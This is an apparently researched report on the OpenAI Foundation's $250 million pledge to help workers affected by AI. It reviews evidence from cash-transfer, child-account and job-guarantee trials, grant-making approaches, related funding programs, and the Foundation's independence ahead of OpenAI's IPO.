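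Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved more than a third of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. In 2021, over 135 countries agreed to a minimum corporate tax of 15% to limit this, but a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from its main parts.

Taxes on consumption are harder to escape because customers rarely move to avoid them. They also give poorer countries some revenue. Kenya can tax a Kenyan's subscription to ChatGPT, but not the gains that American shareholders make when OpenAI's value rises. A country with money to invest could set up a wealth fund to buy foreign shares, as Norway has. For countries without that money, international windfall payments may be the only idea on the list that would give them a share of the profits.

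### What a pilot can show about a tax

A foundation can pay for a trial of wage-loss insurance, but it cannot tax anyone. It could still ask 50 companies to use their real accounts to calculate what they would owe under a proposed rent tax, and hire tax lawyers to look for ways the companies could pay less. That would show whether the definitions work and how much the paperwork costs. Researchers could also test an adaptive rule on several decades of past data to see when it would have raised rates by mistake.

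These exercises wouldn't show how much investment a tax would drive away, because companies have no reason to move a data center to avoid a hypothetical tax. They also couldn't show how much of the tax workers would eventually pay through lower wages, which depends on years of investment decisions across the economy. Real tax changes are better evidence, and the Foundation could pay researchers to study states or countries before and after such changes.

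A small wealth fund is easier to test because the Foundation could put real money into it. At a 4% draw, $50 million would pay $1,000 a year to 2,000 people. A town could learn how to choose managers, track who is eligible and explain a year of investment losses. But a fund that small would tempt few politicians, so the test would be weak evidence of whether Congress could leave $6.75 trillion alone.

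## Paying the gains out

A government that has raised money from AI's gains must still choose what to give people. Siddarth and Zaremba list six kinds of payment, all meant to give people "durable claims" on economic growth.

| Form | What a person gets | Who might run it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Regular cash | A tax or benefits agency | People buy what they need most | Legislators can cut it |
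| Capital | Shares or a savings account | A state treasury or fund manager | It can grow over time | It helps slowly, and prices can fall |
| Public goods and essential services | Health care, schooling, transport | Governments and contractors | It covers large, unpredictable bills | It may not be what a person lacks |
| Jobs or public works | A wage for useful local work | Towns, nonprofits | It provides routine and company as well as pay | Good jobs are hard to create quickly |
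| Computing power | An allowance of AI use | Cloud companies or a public data center | People can use tools they could not afford | It is worth little to people who can't use it well |
| Data rights | Control over personal data, perhaps a fee | A trust, cooperative or union | People can bargain as a group | One person's data earns very little |

Researchers have tested cash far more than anything else on the list.

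### Three years of cash in Texas and Illinois

The most thorough American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions. A lottery chose them from 3,000 volunteers aged 21 to 40, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Household incomes had averaged about $29,900, so the money raised them by around 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys with state wage records and time diaries kept on participants' phones. The table gives the results from the paper's January 2026 revision.

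| Outcome | Recipients compared with the $50 group |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the labor market | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Working time | 1–2 hours a week less |
| Own income, excluding the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer, from 7.8 months |
| Job quality | No improvement |
| Degrees completed, businesses started | No significant change |
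| Well-being | Better in the first year, then no different |

Few recipients stopped working. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that as the pandemic eased, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the comparison group. It estimates that the payments reduced employment by about two percentage points in the later years. The revised estimate is larger, probably because it uses wage records, which show a bigger reduction than the surveys do.

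Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. A household earned 28 cents less for each dollar it received, so $1,000 left it about $720 better off. People spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the study rules out even small increases in childcare or job search. Any gain in hourly wages was below 58 cents, so the cash did not let people hold out for much better jobs.

The effects on health were also disappointing. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year but not afterwards, according to an OpenResearch report quoted by Futurism. Inflation may explain a little of this, because $1,000 bought about 15% less by the end than at the start. People may also have become used to the money.

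Sam Altman helped fund the trial, and OpenResearch, the nonprofit that organized it, grew out of a project he started. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. Altman had argued in 2016 that the country would need a basic income and should test one first. The researchers, two of whom worked at OpenResearch, registered their plans in advance and published results that gave his idea only modest support. This makes it less likely that the funders shaped the findings.

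### Why other pilots look more favorable

American cities and charities ran at least 122 such pilots between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million, almost twice the Foundation's pledge. Advocates and skeptics read the results differently. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash programs, reviewed more than 40 pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concluded that cash strengthens employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, looked at the 30 randomized trials with employment results. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points across all 30 trials but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

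Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, but the large trials deserve more weight regardless of who does the analysis. In a trial with the median 151 recipients and 175 controls, chance alone could shift the estimated effect on employment by about 11 percentage points in either direction. On average, 37% of participants also dropped out of the research. If people who lost their jobs were less likely to answer the last survey, cash would look better than it was.

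The Economic Security Project also counts evidence from pilots without a randomized comparison group. In Texas and Illinois, employment rose 14 points among people who received the payments, but people who received almost nothing did slightly better. Without that comparison, the rise would have looked like an effect of the payments.

A German trial published in 2025 was more encouraging. From spring 2021, about 140,000 private donors funded payments of €1,200 a month to 122 people for three years, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working* (2025) reports that the published comparison covers 107 of the recipients and 1,580 controls. Recipients worked as many hours as the controls and had better mental health. But with so few recipients, four or five more people out of work would have produced an effect as large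 as the American one.

Both trials compared cash payments with small payments or none, but a government would usually choose between cash and the benefits it already provides. A systematic review, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, found only limited evidence that a basic income does better than existing assistance with conditions attached.

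Some benefits barely show up in such studies. Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter, followed people who received about $1,300 a month in Google-funded pilots near San Francisco. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Tan described parents taking their children to a birthday party at an amusement park for the first time. Those outings are a real gain regardless of what happens to employment.

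### Paying everyone in Alaska

The trials paid a few people scattered among many who got nothing. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, so its results also include the effect on local businesses when nearly everyone has more to spend.

No other state is quite like Alaska, so *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares it with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of states that together matched Alaska's employment before the dividend. The mix was about 42% Utah and 34% Wyoming, according to Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?*. After 1982, employment in the real Alaska was no lower than in the synthetic one. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

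Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled each other out. Some people worked less because they had more money, while shops and restaurants hired more because customers spent more. Jobs that depend on local customers held up better than others, which fits that explanation.

The result is reassuring about small payments, but Alaska's dividend was $1,606 in 2019, compared with $12,000 a year in Texas and Illinois. Most people could not live on it for more than a few weeks. The money also came from oil and investments, not from taxes on Alaskans. If a national dividend were funded by taxing people who would otherwise have spent the money, shops would gain little extra business.

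### Accounts for children and grants of capital

Capital gives people something they own, but a modest grant produces little income. The $36,000 that each recipient got in Texas and Illinois would yield $120 a month if someone invested it and withdrew 4% a year.

Most existing programs start at birth, so that the money has time to grow. Under an approach known as baby bonds, Connecticut invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The 2025 federal tax law gives $1,000 to children born from 2025 through 2028. Connecticut's first recipients will not reach 18 until 2041, so nobody can yet say whether baby bonds help people buy homes or start businesses.

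The longest American trial began in Oklahoma in 2007. Researchers put $1,000 in a college savings account for each of 1,360 randomly chosen newborns and compared them with 1,347 others, according to WashU's *Long-term study reveals asset-building success of Child Development Accounts* (2010). The Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future* reports that after 14 years the deposit had grown to $2,300 and the children's accounts held $4,373 on average, including other savings. The children were also more hopeful about the future and better at math than the comparison group. *Effects of Child Development Accounts on early social-emotional development* (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2014) suggests that an account changes what parents expect of a child, which may then change how they raise the child.

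Mott helped pay for this research, and the 14-year results come too early to show how many children finished college. The clearest finding is that when accounts were not automatic, better-off families were much more likely to have one. But opening an account automatically is not always enough. Britain did so for children born between 2002 and 2011 whose parents had not opened one, and by 2024 hundreds of thousands of young adults had not claimed their money.

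A lump sum for adults works faster. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues compared villages where every adult received about $500 at once with villages where adults received the same amount over two years. The lump sum led to more new businesses. But a Kenyan villager with no access to credit has more use for starting capital than most American office workers do. A displaced worker who puts the money into a business that fails also has nothing left to live on.

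### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The program ran from October 2020 to March 2024 and covered 112 people. After about eight weeks of preparation, participants took a subsidized job with a private employer or joined a new social enterprise, whose work included gardening, childcare and renovating furniture. They earned at least the minimum set by collective bargaining, about €1,500 a month at first, and could refuse a job without losing benefits.

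Kasy and Lehner helped design the program and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They split the first 62 participants into matched pairs and drew lots to decide which member of each pair would start four months before the other. By February 2021, the early group's income was about €390 a month higher than the later group's. Early starters also felt more secure, more active and better recognized by others, but their physical health had not changed.

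To measure longer-term results, Kasy and Lehner compared participants with similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for 771 days, compared with 216 for the other group. Subsidized jobs account for most of the difference, but participants also spent more days in unsubsidized jobs, 198 compared with 169. The gains in well-being were still present in early 2022.

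The program nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the town, and the fall was larger than in any of 25 comparison towns. The evidence that the guaranteed jobs didn't displace other jobs is less certain. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to a synthetic version of the town, but changes of that size were common in the comparison towns. The comparison of well-being is also weaker because only about 30% of the people asked to take the survey in nearby towns in 2022 responded.

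A job guarantee costs more than benefits. INET Oxford, a research institute, had forecast a cost of €29,841 per participant a year, about the same as a year of unemployment. Actual public spending was 28% higher for each participant than for similar people elsewhere, at €1,092 a month compared with €850. The state recovered some of this spending through taxes and social contributions.

An American version would pay much more. Representative Ayanna Pressley's October 2026 resolution calls for locally run jobs at $25 an hour or more, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A full-time job at that rate costs $52,000 a year in wages alone, so the whole pledge would employ about 4,800 people for one year. Private employers who pay less than $25 would have to raise wages or lose staff. It would also be harder to organize useful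 work for five million people across a country than for 45 people in a town's social enterprise.

### Services, computing power and data

Free services suit costs that are too large or unpredictable for a monthly check to cover. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid to low-income adults. Amy Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and colleagues found that after about two years, coverage had cut the rate of depression by nine percentage points and almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills. It had no detectable effect on blood pressure or employment. Medicaid would not have helped someone who already had good insurance but couldn't pay the rent, so services work better alongside cash than in place of it.

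Hardly anyone has tested sharing AI's gains by giving people computing power. In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of a future AI model's capacity to use, sell or donate. A $20 monthly subscription for every American adult would cost about $65 billion a year at full price. The closest evidence is the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, which helped strong businesses and hurt weak ones, so equal access could widen income gaps.

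If people could sell their allowance, it would become a cash benefit with an unstable value. If the price of computing halved every year, an allowance worth $100 a month would fall to $12.50 a month after three years. A fixed dollar amount of computing would avoid that, but cash would be simpler.

There is even less evidence that data rights can provide income. European law lets people see, delete and move their personal data, but it does not entitle them to payment for it. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend", which never became law. Even if an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue paid out 10% of it for data, each American adult would get about $19 a year. A group could also use its data to bargain over things other than money, such as what an employer records about its staff. Siddarth and Zaremba mention "new forms of data governance" but don't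 describe one, so the Foundation would have to pay someone to design it before anyone could run a trial.

### Cash, ownership or work

*AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk favors a "universal high income" from the government, while Altman wants people to own a share of what AI produces. Pressley and other supporters of a job guarantee want the government to offer work. The three sides disagree partly about what people need and partly about what a future government is likely to take away.

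People who prefer jobs argue that money can't replace the routine, company and recognition that work provides. In Marienthal, part of Gramatneusiedl, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied the closure of the town's only large factory during the Great Depression and found that people without work lost their sense of time and purpose. But those families had also become very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. The modern program cannot separate the effects of gaining them either, because participants received a job and an extra €390 a month together.

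The lasting gains in Austria can't be fairly compared with the fading ones in Texas and Illinois because the participants were too different. The Austrians were 45 on average and had spent more than four of the previous ten years unemployed, while most of the Americans were under 40 and many already had jobs.

The case for ownership is mostly political. Its supporters think legislators are more likely to cut a benefit than to confiscate an account in someone's name. Alaska's politicians have overridden the dividend formula for years, which suggests that a state-owned fund gives weak protection. No trial can show whether a political promise will last thirty years. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the US government 5% of its shares, and a fund to distribute the money was under discussion, according to UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026). At the June valuation,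 that stake would fund a single payment of about $158 per adult.

Cash also reaches people who are ill or caring for someone, whom a job guarantee may miss. The evidence is most consistent with using cash as the base and offering jobs to people who want them. Ownership is then mainly a way to finance the cash.

### What a trial would cost

Repeating the Texas and Illinois payments would cost

1,000 people × $1,000 × 36 months = $36 million

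The pledge would therefore pay for about seven such groups, not counting the cost of staff, surveys and comparison groups. The comparison group's $50 payments add $3.6 million, bringing the total for each trial to $39.6 million, so the pledge would pay for six trials.

Making the comparison group twice as large as the group that gets the money saves a lot, because each recipient costs $36,000 and each control only $1,800. An equally precise trial with 1,333 people in each group would cost about $50 million in payments.

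A trial that compared cash with work would add more than another trial of cash alone. The Foundation could offer one group $12,000 a year and another a public job that pays the same. At $25 an hour, that is about nine hours of work a week, which may be enough to improve mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in British surveys that people who moved into eight hours or less of paid work a week had better mental health, and that longer hours added little. With 1,000 people in each group, three years of cash and wages would cost $72 million, plus supervisors and materials. The Foundation could also follow people after the payments end. An evaluation in Georgia does this with credit records 18 months after the last payment, according to the UBI Piloters Network (2026).

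Paying everyone in a town would let researchers measure the effects on local shops, rents and wages. At $1,000 a month for three years, the pledge would cover about 6,900 adults. Payments of $1,000 a year, like Alaska's in 2025, would cover 83,000 people over the same period, but researchers would learn little about living on the money.

### If wages have collapsed

The Texas and Illinois trial took place while pay for low-income workers was rising quickly. It measured how much recipients cut their hours when work was available. If AI had removed most of that work, they would have had far less choice about their hours. A fall in hours would also matter less, because machines would be producing the goods.

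The payments also supplemented other income. The average household had about $42,000 a year with the money, while a household that lost all its wages would have had $12,000. How recipients spent the extra money is therefore weak evidence of how people would manage on $1,000 a month alone. Recipients also knew that the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs.

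A trial is funded with outside money, but a national program would have to be funded through taxes or cuts to other public spending. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the economy's current output. If housing stayed scarce, landlords could take part of the money by raising rents. A trial with a thousand recipients spread over 19 counties is too small to show this, because it doesn't affect rents.

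Andrew Clark found in British data that losing a job hurt people's well-being less where more people around them were also unemployed. A future with little work could therefore be easier to bear than today's trials suggest, but communities could also decline together, as Marienthal did in the 1930s.

The Foundation could get closer to those conditions by running a trial in a place where a large employer has just closed, offering some residents cash, others work and others both. Participants would still buy goods from places where people earn wages, and some would move to those places.

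## Handing out the money

Siddarth and Zaremba mention several ways the Foundation can get a trial like that run. It can invite anyone to apply, choose an established partner, help start a new organization or hire its own staff to do the work. The choice affects who gets the money and how easily outsiders can trace it.

### Open calls

An open call helps a funder find people it doesn't know. A county job center with a good idea for a wage-insurance pilot has no other obvious way to reach a foundation in San Francisco. Published criteria also make favoritism easier to spot, because rejected applicants can compare the rules with the list of winners.

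Unsuccessful applicants bear much of the cost of distributing grants. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the OpenAI Foundation's first open call, for a community program called the People-First AI Fund, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. About 7% of them, 208 organizations, received grants. If each application took 20 hours, the unsuccessful ones took about 56,000 hours in total. At $40 an hour, that is $2.2 million of charities' time, or 5.5% of the $40.5 million awarded.

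A funder can reduce this waste by asking for a short letter first. If the letter took three hours and only the best 400 applicants had to write a full proposal, the 3,000 applicants would spend a total of 17,000 hours instead of 60,000. Some applicants with good ideas would be rejected at the first stage because they write poor letters, but long applications also favor skilled grant writers.

Open calls also tend to produce many small projects. The pledge would fund 1,250 grants of $200,000, but hardly any would be large enough to pay for a trial with thousands of participants. To get trials of that size, the Foundation would have to ask for them specifically, or choose several applicants and persuade them to run the same trial.

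### Partners, new organizations and staff

A partnership suits a project that depends on one institution's powers or records. For example, if a state labor department and a university run a wage-insurance trial together, the department can use its own earnings data to follow participants. A large partner also has the reviewers, lawyers and accountants that a young foundation lacks.

Partnerships favor institutions the funder already knows, and a partner may adapt the project to suit its own priorities. A partner that passes the money on also adds a layer of costs. For example, if it keeps 10% to run the program and the final recipients spend 15% of what they get on administration, about 77 cents of each dollar pays for the work. Some of that administration is useful because it includes checking how the money was spent.

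Starting a new organization makes sense when nobody is doing the job. For example, the missing American data on pay, age, occupation and AI use might need a permanent home that no university wants to provide. OpenResearch, which organized the cash trial in Texas and Illinois, shows that a new research group can produce serious work.

But new organizations often struggle to match established ones, as the newer WorkAdvance training programs did. A new group may also depend on its first funder for years. If the Foundation paid all of a $10 million yearly budget in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% in the next three, it would spend $25 million over four years instead of $40 million. The group would have to find other supporters early, and even one doing good work might close if it couldn't.

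The Foundation's own staff can start work without writing a proposal, and they can use the AI models and staff time that the company must provide for free. They are a good choice for small, exploratory work, such as an early version of an economic simulation. Judging that work fairly is harder for them, because criticizing a project may mean criticizing a colleague or a boss. An in-house team can also hire away economists whom outside institutions need for independent research.

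### The Econ Lab

By August 2026 the Foundation was advertising for someone to lead an "Econ Lab". Its job ad, *Head of Econ Lab*, describes a small team running "a portfolio of bets" on how the economy would work if AI matched or exceeded people at most valuable tasks. The bets might include building a community of economists who take that possibility seriously, simulating whole economies, and developing new economic theories.

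The job is part of the AI Resilience program, which also covers biosecurity, model safety, cybersecurity, and children and youth. Zaremba had written in June that the Foundation was developing the economic work as a separate program. Either the plan changed or the lab is only one part of the economic work. A change of plan would explain why jobs are missing from the Foundation's later lists of its main programs. It would also mean that the economic work has to compete with the program's other subjects for Zaremba's attention.

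The head of the lab would choose which research to fund, recruit the people to run it and end projects that were not working. For each project, they would decide whether to hire someone, make a grant, offer a fellowship or commission outside research. They would also prepare documents that let the Foundation's leaders trust the portfolio "without reviewing every proposal". That would speed up decisions, but the program would depend heavily on one person's judgment.

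The advertisement suggests hiring an economist with practical experience, a specialist in growth or theory, and an expert on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose control of their future as AI takes over more of what they do. The head's salary is $300,000 to $600,000. Even if the head and the three hires each earned $450,000, their salaries would total $1.8 million a year, less than 1% of the pledge.

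The lab fits the Foundation's interest in forecasting and in an economy with much less paid work, but it seems poorly suited to help with unemployment claims or a job-search program in Ohio. The advertised role requires someone who can work out which policies might be useful, but the projects named in the advertisement are all research. If the lab controls most of the $250 million, displaced workers may see little of it for some time.

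When a funder manages research as a portfolio, one large success can make up for several failures. But the funder may end a project too soon, as one might have done with Project QUEST after its first two years. The Foundation could avoid that mistake by deciding in advance which result would lead it to end a project, and when.

### Hiring

In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and said it was recruiting for more than 20 roles. By 23 October it listed 15 openings, none in economics. It may have filled the Econ Lab post, paused the search or dropped the idea.

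Two of the 15 jobs were grant operations director and grants officer. People in these roles usually check that recipients are eligible, draw up contracts and release payments. A foundation with too few of them can pay even excellent projects late.

The Foundation had also been looking for an executive director since March. It had named nobody by 23 June, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), although it had hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations who would report to that person. The ten headlines on the Foundation's news page in early November mentioned new board members but no executive director. Without one, the board and program heads have to make decisions that would normally fall to a chief executive, such as how much money the economic work should get compared with medical research.

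### What the Foundation had announced by December

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation had identified any grant as part of the $250 million. None of the ten items on its news page on 5 November announced one, and press reports on its finances from the first days of December did not mention one. The Foundation could have announced a grant later in November that those reports left out, and it still had until the end of December to keep its promise of first initiatives in 2026.

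The Foundation may already have paid out some of the money, since funders often sign grants months before they publicize them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), in an excerpt from *The New York Times*, notes that the new tax filing covers the Foundation's finances only up to 31 December 2025. The Foundation made the pledge almost five months later, so the filing cannot show whether it has paid any of the money.

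凤凰网 reported $1 billion in grant commitments for the eight months to early December, which leaves plenty of room for economic grants. The table adds up other commitments from 2026 whose size is public. Makanju announced the health commitment in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, and Inside Philanthropy reported in June that the Foundation was still finalizing the AI resilience grants.

| Commitment in 2026 | Amount |
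|---|---|
| Life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's | $100 million |
| AI resilience, excluding the economy | over $130 million |
| People-First AI Fund | $59.5 million |
| Health, through the civil society program | $100 million |
| Forecasts for farmers | $60 million |
| Total | about $450 million |

If the Foundation had approved all of these and none overlap, about $550 million of the $1 billion went to other work. Projects on health data and AI for less widely spoken languages probably account for some of it. Because $550 million is more than twice the pledge, the Foundation could have approved the entire $250 million without saying so, or none of it.

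### Programs often confused with the pledge

Several other grant programs carry the OpenAI name, and some help the same kinds of people.

| Program | Who pays | Amount | Recipients | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | The Foundation | $50 million | 208 US community groups ($40.5 million), then a few larger grants ($9.5 million) | Open call for the first round; recipients choose how to spend the money |
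| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | The Foundation | $50 million | 163 US nonprofits | Open call; yearly budgets of $500,000 to $10 million; recipients choose how to spend the money |
| Cities Deliver | The OpenAI and Rockefeller foundations | $50 million | Applications closed on 29 November 2026 | Nonprofits working with city governments anywhere; $500,000 to $2 million each |
| Policy grants | The company | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its AI models | 14 projects | Six months of work, with results in 2027 |
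| King's Trust partnership | The company | £1 million | A British youth charity | AI skills for up to 25,000 young people over 18 months |

The People-First AI Fund started before the Foundation took its present name. Applications for the first round ran from 8 September to 8 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025), and closed shortly before the recapitalization. The second round of $9.5 million went largely to health groups, including Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. The six recipients the Foundation named would average about $1.6 million each, eight times the first-round average.

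For 2026 the Foundation changed the fund's priorities to community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. A year earlier, "economic opportunity" was one of the three areas. Applications closed on 15 July, according to the Foundation's *Committing to communities*. The budget limits come from fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants. Recipients may use any company's AI products, or none.

Some of this year's grants are close to what Siddarth and Zaremba want for people with little access to experts. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand their rent records and respond to eviction. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance is testing AI to help take in new cases and provide information in several languages. But the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) credits these grants to the People-First AI Fund, so they don't count toward the $250 million.

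The 2026 grants average about $307,000, which is 3% of the yearly budget of the largest eligible charity but 61% of the smallest one's. A small group that hired staff with such a grant might have to lay them off when the money ran out. The Foundation may have adjusted the grants to each charity's size, which would reduce the problem.

Cities Deliver is the closest of these programs to the pledge in its aims, because "economic mobility" is one of its four subjects, along with public health, the environment and civic engagement. Its $50 million could pay for 25 to 100 grants if all of it went to grants. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation hope to reach 100 million city residents, which works out at 50 cents each. That could be enough for a flood warning or a better city website, but not for helping someone through a long job search. The $50 million is a joint figure, so it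 can't all be counted as the OpenAI Foundation's money.

The company's policy grants overlap most with the pledge's research. The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when an entire occupation changes, so workers would not have to prove that AI took their particular job. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute are preparing scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption, with signs governments could use to choose policies.

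Several of the OpenAI grants have little to do with jobs. One tests how countries could share information about AI and biological risks, and another studies how well South Korea's parliament performs oversight. On average, each project gets about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits, which can pay for a report or a prototype but not a large trial. The pledge is 250 times the grants' total cash.

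The gift to the King's Trust, which OpenAI announced in November, prioritizes young people who are not in work or education. If the program reaches its target, the gift comes to £40 per person, so the training will have to be short or rely on other funding.

### RAISE US

The largest effort the Foundation has publicly associated itself with is RAISE US, a nonprofit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched on 25 June 2026. By then it had raised more than $500 million and was aiming for $1 billion in multi-year commitments, according to *RAISE US* (Constantin, 2026).

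Press reports differ on which part of OpenAI is involved. Constantin and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) name "OpenAI" among the funders. But *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), an Associated Press report run by ABC News, lists the OpenAI Foundation as an "anchor partner". Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) and Chalfant's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (2026) also name the Foundation. The backer is therefore almost certainly the nonprofit Foundation.

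It is unclear how much the Foundation gave to RAISE US. An equal split of $500 million among two dozen backers would be about $21 million each, but the Foundation, as an anchor partner, probably gave more. It is also unclear whether the money counts toward the $250 million pledge. The timing and purpose fit, since RAISE US launched four weeks after the pledge and helps workers adapt to AI. If the contribution does count, it may be the first large use of the pledge, although the Foundation has not presented it that way.

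RAISE US will begin with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and with large employers such as UPS and General Motors. It wants to connect schools more closely with employers, test incentives to keep people in work and explore changes to corporate taxes. Its advisers include the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty, and Liz Shuler, who leads the country's largest union federation.

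This program is more conventional than the one Siddarth and Zaremba describe and puts more emphasis on education and training. Working with employers from the start is sensible, because the best training programs do the same. But the employers who pay for RAISE US may also be cutting jobs, and they have an interest in training people for their own vacancies. Randomized trials in the four states would show whether the workers benefit too.

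### Humanity AI and Anthropic

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, started Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year program. No leading AI company is a founder. The program averages $100 million a year across several causes, one of which is labor and the economy.

In September Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million in an open call for US nonprofits, with applications due by 21 October. Among projects that depended on AI models, it gave priority to those using models anyone can download and run. Communities had to set the goals of each project, and a project could oppose an AI system as well as build one, so a workers' group fighting an employer's monitoring software would fit the rules easily. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement doesn't exclude such a group, but the group might prefer money with no link to an AI company.

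Anthropic's Economic Futures Program is easy to mistake for the pledge because of its name. Anthropic started it in June 2025, eleven months before the Foundation published *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. The program began by organizing policy events and offering researchers credits for Anthropic's models and grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on work and productivity. A grant of that size can pay for a few months of data analysis. Anthropic's more distinctive contribution is its data on how people use Claude, which outside economists could not collect themselves.

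These funders could easily duplicate each other's work, most likely on training, which politicians and employers both like. The Foundation would add more by funding what the others seem to avoid, such as a wage-insurance trial large enough to show whether employers lower their pay offers in response.

### A checklist for following the money

- **Grant lists.** A useful list would give each recipient's name, the amount, the purpose and the length of the grant, and show whether it counts toward the $250 million. That last detail matters because the Foundation could otherwise reach its total by relabeling grants from other programs.

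- **Tax filings.** US charities must list the American organizations to which they give more than $5,000 in a year. The Foundation's filing for 2026 is due in May 2027, but it can get an extension to November. The filing for 2025 reached the press only at the start of December 2026, so the first official record of grants under the pledge may not appear until late 2027. For recipients abroad, the public form gives the region and the amount but need not give names.

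- **Payment dates.** A foundation may approve a grant in June, sign the contract in October and pay in yearly installments. If it approved $30 million over three years, the recipient might have only $10 million after the first. Contracts can also make later payments depend on results.

- **Money that passes through a partner.** A grant to RAISE US would appear in the Foundation's filing as one payment. Finding out which training centers received the money would require the partner's own filing or grant list, which could come a year later.

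- **Direct work.** Salaries and contracts for the Econ Lab would count as the Foundation's expenses, not as grants. Unless the Foundation publishes a budget for the lab, outsiders will find it hard to separate that spending from the rest of the AI Resilience program.

- **Published evaluations.** Researchers can register a trial with the American Economic Association before it starts, including what they will measure and when. Readers can later check whether the results appeared, whether the researchers changed the measures, and whether the Foundation published disappointing results as readily as good ones.

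## Keeping the work independent of a company going public

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in shares of OpenAI, which is now preparing an IPO. Some findings could lower the share price, so the foundation could lose money by publishing them, whereas other foundations usually risk little more than embarrassment when they publish an unwelcome finding.

### Reactions to the pledge

Few people seem to have responded publicly to the pledge. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* mostly summarized the announcement, but noted that Altman had joined those who call predictions of a "jobs apocalypse" overblown. SiliconSnark's blog post *OpenAI Just Budgeted $250 Million* (2026) joked about an "Oops, We Automated Your Job" fund and conceded that the sum was "not a tiny side pot". The closest a watchdog came to judging the pledge was in September, when Not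 For Private Gain listed jobs and economic impact among the grantmaking areas that fit the Foundation's mission, but complained that the Foundation was slow to hire and to make grants.

Economists, unions and investors appear to have published no detailed response to the $250 million program. The union leader Liz Shuler advises RAISE US, which the Foundation backs, but that is not an endorsement of the program. The silence is hard to interpret because the Foundation had named no recipients, so there was little to assess, and some of the people best placed to criticize the program may hope for a grant from it.

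Critics have said much more about the Foundation and the company in general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the close ties between the two and about subpoenas to nonprofit critics in litigation over the restructuring. Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, pointed out that a public benefit corporation's own board decides how to weigh the public's interests and what to report about them. In April, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics saw the company's policy paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

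The broadest criticism came in November from the legal scholar Lévesque (2026), whose *Public Good or Private Gain?* compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She concluded that all three end up favoring financial interests when those conflict with their missions, despite their different legal structures. She studied how companies behave, and a charity's grants could turn out differently.

### Was the pledge made for the IPO?

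By late May, employers were openly linking job cuts to AI. In their report on the pledge, Soni and Seetharaman named the payments company Block and the bank Standard Chartered as examples. The Foundation made its pledge on 27 May. On 8 June, OpenAI disclosed that it had "recently submitted" a confidential draft of the document it needs for an IPO. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", according to CBS News.

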